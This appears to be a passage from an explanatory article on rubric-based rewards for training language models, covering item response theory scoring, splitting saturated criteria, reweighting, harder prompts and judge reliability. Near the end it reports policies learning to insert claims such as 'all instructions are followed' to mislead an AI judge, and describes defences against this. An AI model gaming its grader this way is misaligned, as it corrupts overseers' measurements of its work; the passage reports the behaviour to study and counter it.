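Adaptive testing works only if the question bank contains hard enough questions. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* compared mathematically gifted pupils' scores on an adaptive and a conventional intelligence test and found similar ceiling effects in both. The pupils averaged 16.6 out of 19 on an arithmetic subtest.

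Above-level testing gives students a test written for older students. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) discusses the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave seventh-graders the SAT, a US college entrance exam, so that their scores could spread out. According to *What Is Mathematical Giftedness?*, Johns Hopkins University uses the SAT in the same way to identify gifted 12- and 13-year-olds.

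The differences such tests reveal seem to be real. Wai and Brown cite research that found a positive relationship between ability and creativity even among exceptionally talented people. But a slightly harder test may not be enough. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, some ninth-graders got perfect scores even on a version of an ability test that its developers recommend for high-ability pupils of that age.

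### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) uses the two-parameter model to calculate a training reward. An ordinary rubric reward adds up points, so two responses that meet different criteria can tie. The paper's method, Rubric Response Theory, treats the verdicts on a response like a pupil's test answers and estimates the response quality that best explains them.

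A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion's text. During training, the software updates the network using the latest verdicts. The reward is the response's most probable quality given its verdicts, assuming quality is normally distributed.

The method replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, $P = \Phi(a(z-b))$, so the reward depends on which criteria a response meets as well as how many. With the logistic curve, two responses that meet the same number of equally discriminating criteria would still tie. The table shows the rewards for a rubric with three criteria, at difficulties of −1 (easy), 0 (medium) and 1 (hard). Each criterion has a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1.

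| Criteria met | Points | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 2 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 2 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 1 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 1 | −0.34 |

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. These are the average shares of criteria that the policy's responses met:

| Reward | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| No training | 71.0% |
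| GRPO with rubric points | 73.4% |
| POW3R, a reweighting method described below | 74.3% |
| Rubric Response Theory, network fixed | 74.6% |
| Rubric Response Theory, network updated | 75.1% |

The full method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO on average. On the medical and science prompts, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including all the hard and very hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, but each condition had only one training run. The average gain disappeared with two other policies. Compared with GRPO, the method lost 0.2 points when the policy was Qwen3.5-2B and gained only 0.1 when it was Llama 3.1 8B.

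The same model can save judging time. After the judge scores each criterion, the software re-estimates the quality of all eight responses and picks the unjudged criterion with the most total information. With half the criteria, this version came within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric, while GRPO with a random half of the criteria lost 2.3 points. Each training step of the adaptive version took about a quarter less time than when the same method used the full rubric.

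Rubric Response Theory gives the same estimate to any two responses with identical verdicts, so it can't separate them. When every response meets every criterion, the rubric has to change.

### Splitting saturated criteria

*RuACT* shifts part of a saturated criterion's weight to finer criteria. In the medical training run described earlier, 35.69% of criteria were saturated and 25.19% were unreachable (met by none of the eight responses), so only 39% could affect the advantages.

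For each saturated criterion that it selects, the method asks a language model for up to five finer ones. The model sees the prompt and the original criterion but not the responses. The judge then checks the candidates against the group, and the software keeps up to three that some responses meet and others don't. If $w$ is the original weight, $W$ the rubric's total weight and $m$ the number of finer criteria, response $i$ earns

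$$\frac{w}{W}\left[0.5\,e_i + \frac{0.5}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e_{ik}\right]$$

where $e_i$ is the verdict on the original criterion and $e_{ik}$ the verdict on finer criterion $k$. Suppose every response recognises an emergency. The finer criteria might ask whether it tells the patient to call an ambulance, names the warning sign and explains what to avoid in the meantime. A response that does two of these earns 0.83 of the original weight.

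Most candidate criteria failed the check. Of the 93,523 that the judge assessed, 64% received the same verdict for all eight responses, and the software kept only 21%. As the policy improved, the share of candidates that all eight responses met rose from 43% to 54%, so even new criteria were saturated more often.

The table compares these finer criteria with the shuffled control described earlier, which attached them to the wrong original criteria. Ties in reward again count as half right:

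| Rubric | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching finer criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled finer criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

Without the half credit for ties, accuracy on the pairs each rubric separated is roughly 62% for the original rubric, 62% with matching criteria and 54% with shuffled criteria. The matching criteria therefore separated more pairs without reducing accuracy, while the shuffled criteria mostly added noise.

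Finer criteria help less when no response meets the original criterion, because they can reward only the partial progress that some responses already show. *RuACT* reports that adding such a criterion to the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%, so the policy could produce the behaviour but rarely did so unprompted. Its method instead trains the policy to imitate the word probabilities of a copy that can see the criterion, but only when a response written with the criterion in view scores higher than every ordinary response in the group.

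These are the average scores on four medical and scientific benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.04 | 56.52 |
| Reweighting criteria | 45.27 | 57.28 |
| Splitting saturated criteria | 46.98 | 57.34 |
| Teaching unreachable criteria | 46.29 | 57.59 |
| Splitting and teaching | 47.17 | 59.12 |

Splitting clearly beat reweighting on the smaller model, but the two were almost equal on the larger one. The larger model improved most when the method also taught unreachable criteria, so the 2.6-point gain over GRPO does not measure the effect of splitting alone.

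### Writing criteria from two excellent responses

Zhang and colleagues found new criteria by comparing strong responses. Their theorem implies that a judge's errors in scoring the best responses do the most damage, but a weak policy rarely produces such responses. They therefore collected responses from stronger models and had GPT-4.1 look for differences between them that the rubric missed.

In one medical example, two excellent responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, which required the response to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. The full method repeats this step, each time scoring a pool of responses with the current rubric and asking for a criterion that separates the two highest-scoring ones.

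The experiment varied the responses used to refine the rubric. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" pairs came from a pool of 16 responses written by several leading models. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared its responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a version that had already received further training. These are the trained policies' win rates:

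| Rubric | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

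The order is the same in every column. The difference between one good pair and one great pair, which ranges from 0.3 to 4.1 points, is the most informative because both rubrics were refined once. Going from one great pair to four added as much as 6.7 points.

Agreement with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong responses also rose, from 40.3% with the original rubric to 49.2% after refinement with four great pairs. Because ties count as errors here, breaking them at random would also raise agreement. Doing so in 18% of pairs would account for the whole gain, since half of those pairs would come out right. The training results make this explanation unlikely, since random tie-breaking wouldn't favour the rubrics refined with better responses.

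In longer training runs, policies trained with the original rubric or a single refinement peaked early and then got worse. Those trained with the diverse pairs also declined, but much later. A rubric refined once before training can't cover everything a policy will learn to do. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy.

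### Reweighting the criteria that still vary

Developers can also keep the rubric and change its weights during training. No weight can restore the training signal from a saturated criterion, as the earlier proof showed, but weights matter when two criteria favour different responses. Suppose one response recognises the emergency and another mentions the treatment. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the first response gets the higher reward, but swapping the weights gives the second response the higher reward.

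POW3R (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*) gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary most within the group, while Focal Reward (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Focal Reward*) gives more weight to those with the most room for improvement. The table compares their multipliers for a group of eight, using the simplified version of POW3R from *RuACT*, $1+2p(1-p)$, and a simplified version of Focal Reward, $(1-p)^2$.

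| Responses that meet the criterion | Contrast multiplier | Room-for-improvement multiplier | Can affect the advantages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| 1 of 8 | 1.22 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 4 of 8 | 1.50 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 7 of 8 | 1.22 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0 | No |

Contrast weighting gives the same weight to a criterion that one response meets as to one that seven meet. Focal Reward gives far more weight to the criterion that fewer responses meet. It gives the highest weight to a criterion that no response meets, but that weight has no effect. *CompoWorld* (2026) derives the same limitation for its own weighting scheme.

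Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with GRPO on three policies and two datasets. POW3R did better than GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. It changes the developer's weights only during training and uses the original weights for evaluation.

Huang and colleagues trained three policies and tested them on six benchmarks. In all 18 comparisons, the better of two Focal Reward versions beat the best method with fixed weights, and the average gain ranged from 1.38 to 2.50 points. Compared with fixed weights, Focal Reward raised the pass rate by 5 to 10 points on the criteria where the untrained policy had scored lowest, and changed it by less than a point on the easiest criteria. The weights had to keep adapting, since freezing them at their initial values lowered one policy's average from 48.62 to 46.04.

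In this experiment, the judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Responses could therefore still differ slightly on a criterion with a high average, and reweighting could change how much those differences counted. With yes-or-no verdicts, reweighting has less effect as more criteria become saturated, because fewer differences in score remain.

### Harder prompts

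A developer can also lower pass rates by giving the policy harder prompts, much as a talent search gives the SAT to younger pupils. The developer needs no new criteria if the harder prompts already have rubrics, but has to know which prompts are hard for the current policy.

*DARE* (2026) describes several ways to estimate a policy's success rate on each prompt. One is to ask the policy to predict it. Another is to keep a running count of successes and failures for each prompt, starting with one of each. If the policy succeeds in seven of eight attempts, the counts become 8 and 2, for an estimated success rate of 80%. Before new results are added, the old counts are shrunk towards their starting values, because the policy has changed since they were recorded. With a discount factor of 0.9, eight further successes would raise the estimate to 89%.

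The spread of rubric scores within a group is a better guide to a prompt's usefulness than the average score. If every response meets the same five of ten equally weighted criteria, every response scores 0.5, and GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt. Such a mix of saturated and unreachable criteria is plausible, since 75% of the groups in the *RuACT* training run contained both.

Dynamic sampling already uses that spread. In the medical experiment described earlier, it raised the average score by 2.2 points over GRPO, while the full *RuACT* method raised it by 2.6. Most of the gain on these tests therefore didn't require changing the rubric. The two approaches can also work together, because splitting helps with individual criteria in groups that dynamic sampling would keep.

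Training on the hardest prompts can make a policy worse. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) sorted prompts by the average reward of several responses and trained on the quarter with the lowest averages. These policies scored 2.7 to 13.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than policies trained on the same number of easier prompts. The experiment used preference pairs and a reward model instead of GRPO and an AI judge, but the result fits the theory that very low pass rates carry as little information as very high ones. Some prompts may also have had low averages because they were unclear.

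Harder prompts help only if the judge gives the worse responses lower scores. In Son and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen judges gave scores close to the ceiling even on research-level mathematics. Training on harder prompts also may not improve answers to common questions, which a developer may care about more. For example, a policy that gives adequate answers about colds won't necessarily give excellent ones after training on rare diseases.

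### Finer criteria and the purpose of the rubric

A criterion can separate responses without measuring anything important. For example, a medical rubric could include a criterion for naming a drug's manufacturer, and half the responses might well pass. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that breaking criteria into the smallest possible parts weakens the reward and recommends stopping at the smallest meaningful unit.

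Splitting a criterion can also make verdicts more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met during training. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some. The proportion was similar for weak and strong judges. A criterion that requires both a diagnosis and an explanation is therefore a good candidate for splitting, even if it isn't saturated.

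Even sensible new criteria change which responses earn the most reward. Suppose every response names the diagnosis and recognises the emergency, so scores differ only on whether the response mentions the treatment, which has a weight of 0.3. The developer then splits the emergency criterion, which has a weight of 1, into 0.5 for recognising the emergency and 0.5 for finer details about it. A response that mentions the treatment but none of the finer details earns 0.8 for the treatment and emergency combined. One that omits the treatment but includes all the details earns 1.0 and now ranks higher. This is an improvement only if the details matter more than the treatment.

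Rubric Response Theory departs further from the developer's priorities, because its reward ignores the original weights. In the example with three criteria, the response that failed the hard criterion ranked above the one that failed the easy criterion, and would have even if the developer had considered the hard one vital. In Yazdani and colleagues' main experiment, the score with the original weights was still 1.7 points higher than with GRPO, so optimizing this reward didn't conflict with the developer's priorities on average.

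The kind of criterion also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 most often changed the medical rubrics by requiring an explicit statement or justification (16.7% of refinements). Penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%, and more of them came from good pairs than from great ones. In the earlier experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, rubrics that mostly rewarded responses for including content produced longer and less accurate responses. Refining a rubric with excellent responses could worsen this imbalance, although the win rates show no overall harm before the late decline.

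### Less reliable verdicts and new ways to cheat

Finer distinctions may be harder to judge consistently. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so halving a criterion's discrimination removes three-quarters of its information. A finer criterion with a 50% pass rate and a discrimination of 0.5 has an information value of 0.0625, which is no more than that of an ordinary Rasch criterion that 93% of responses meet.

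Keeping only the criteria that split the current group can also select for the judge's mistakes. Suppose every response deserves to pass, but the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. The verdicts will then differ in 34% of groups of eight, and the filter will keep the criterion in those groups. *RuACT* provides some reassurance, because its finer criteria still widened the spread of rewards by 10% to 11% when applied to responses that had not been used to select them.

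Yazdani and colleagues had the judge check each criterion three times, and on average only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority. But they used existing rubrics, and in more than half of the cases every response in the group received the same verdict. Verdicts on criteria written to fall close to the policy's current level could be much less stable. Their statistical model also doesn't correct every kind of error. When they simulated a judge that was lenient towards long responses, using the plain share of criteria met preserved the correct advantages slightly better than their method.

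More criteria also give a policy more to exploit. Early policies in *AdvancedIF* (2025) learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to their responses, which misled the judge. The developers added two criteria that told the judge to look for such tricks, and this solved the problem in their experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each group on a random part of the rubric, so that a policy can't rely on a fixed template. The method can drop similar criteria together, because a policy could otherwise still earn credit from a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion.

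Fan and Yoon designed a check that, unlike these defences, doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. A language model writes a four-option multiple-choice question about the facts that a criterion requires. A reader model first tries the question without seeing the response, and the system revises questions that can be answered that way. If the reader then answers correctly with the response, the response probably contains the facts. This works for specific content, such as a dose or a warning sign, but not for qualities such as tact.

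### Measuring success without the same judge

AI judges measured most of the gains in these experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates. They used one model for both so that differences between two judges' preferences wouldn't affect the comparison, but this means the policies learned to meet the standards of the model that graded them. Their medical policy also scored higher on HealthBench, where an AI judge applies criteria from experts, with the most refined rubric (0.351) than with the original one (0.300).

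A second judge provides a partial check. When Qwen3.7-Max regraded the responses from *RuACT*, the full method still led GRPO by 2.1 points on the smaller model and 2.7 on the larger one. Rao and Callison-Burch tried a similar check on their own rubric-trained policy, but they also generated new responses, so the result was inconclusive. Two judges can also share a weakness, especially if they apply the same rubric.

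Tests with an answer key avoid this problem. One of the six benchmarks for Focal Reward was GPQA Diamond, whose science questions have fixed answers. The best Focal Reward version beat the best fixed weights by 0.9 to 1.1 points, or about two of the test's 198 questions. All three policies improved, but by less than the method's average gain over all six benchmarks.

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no judge during training. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In four training runs, the measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the rubric scores from a panel of three strong judges. With a weak training judge, the measure stopped improving at about the same time as the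 panel's scores, while the training judge's own scores kept rising.

This measure can show when a policy has stopped learning what the rubric requires, but not faults that the rubric leaves out. A developer who adds harder criteria therefore also needs some comparisons in which the grader, preferably a person, never sees the rubric.
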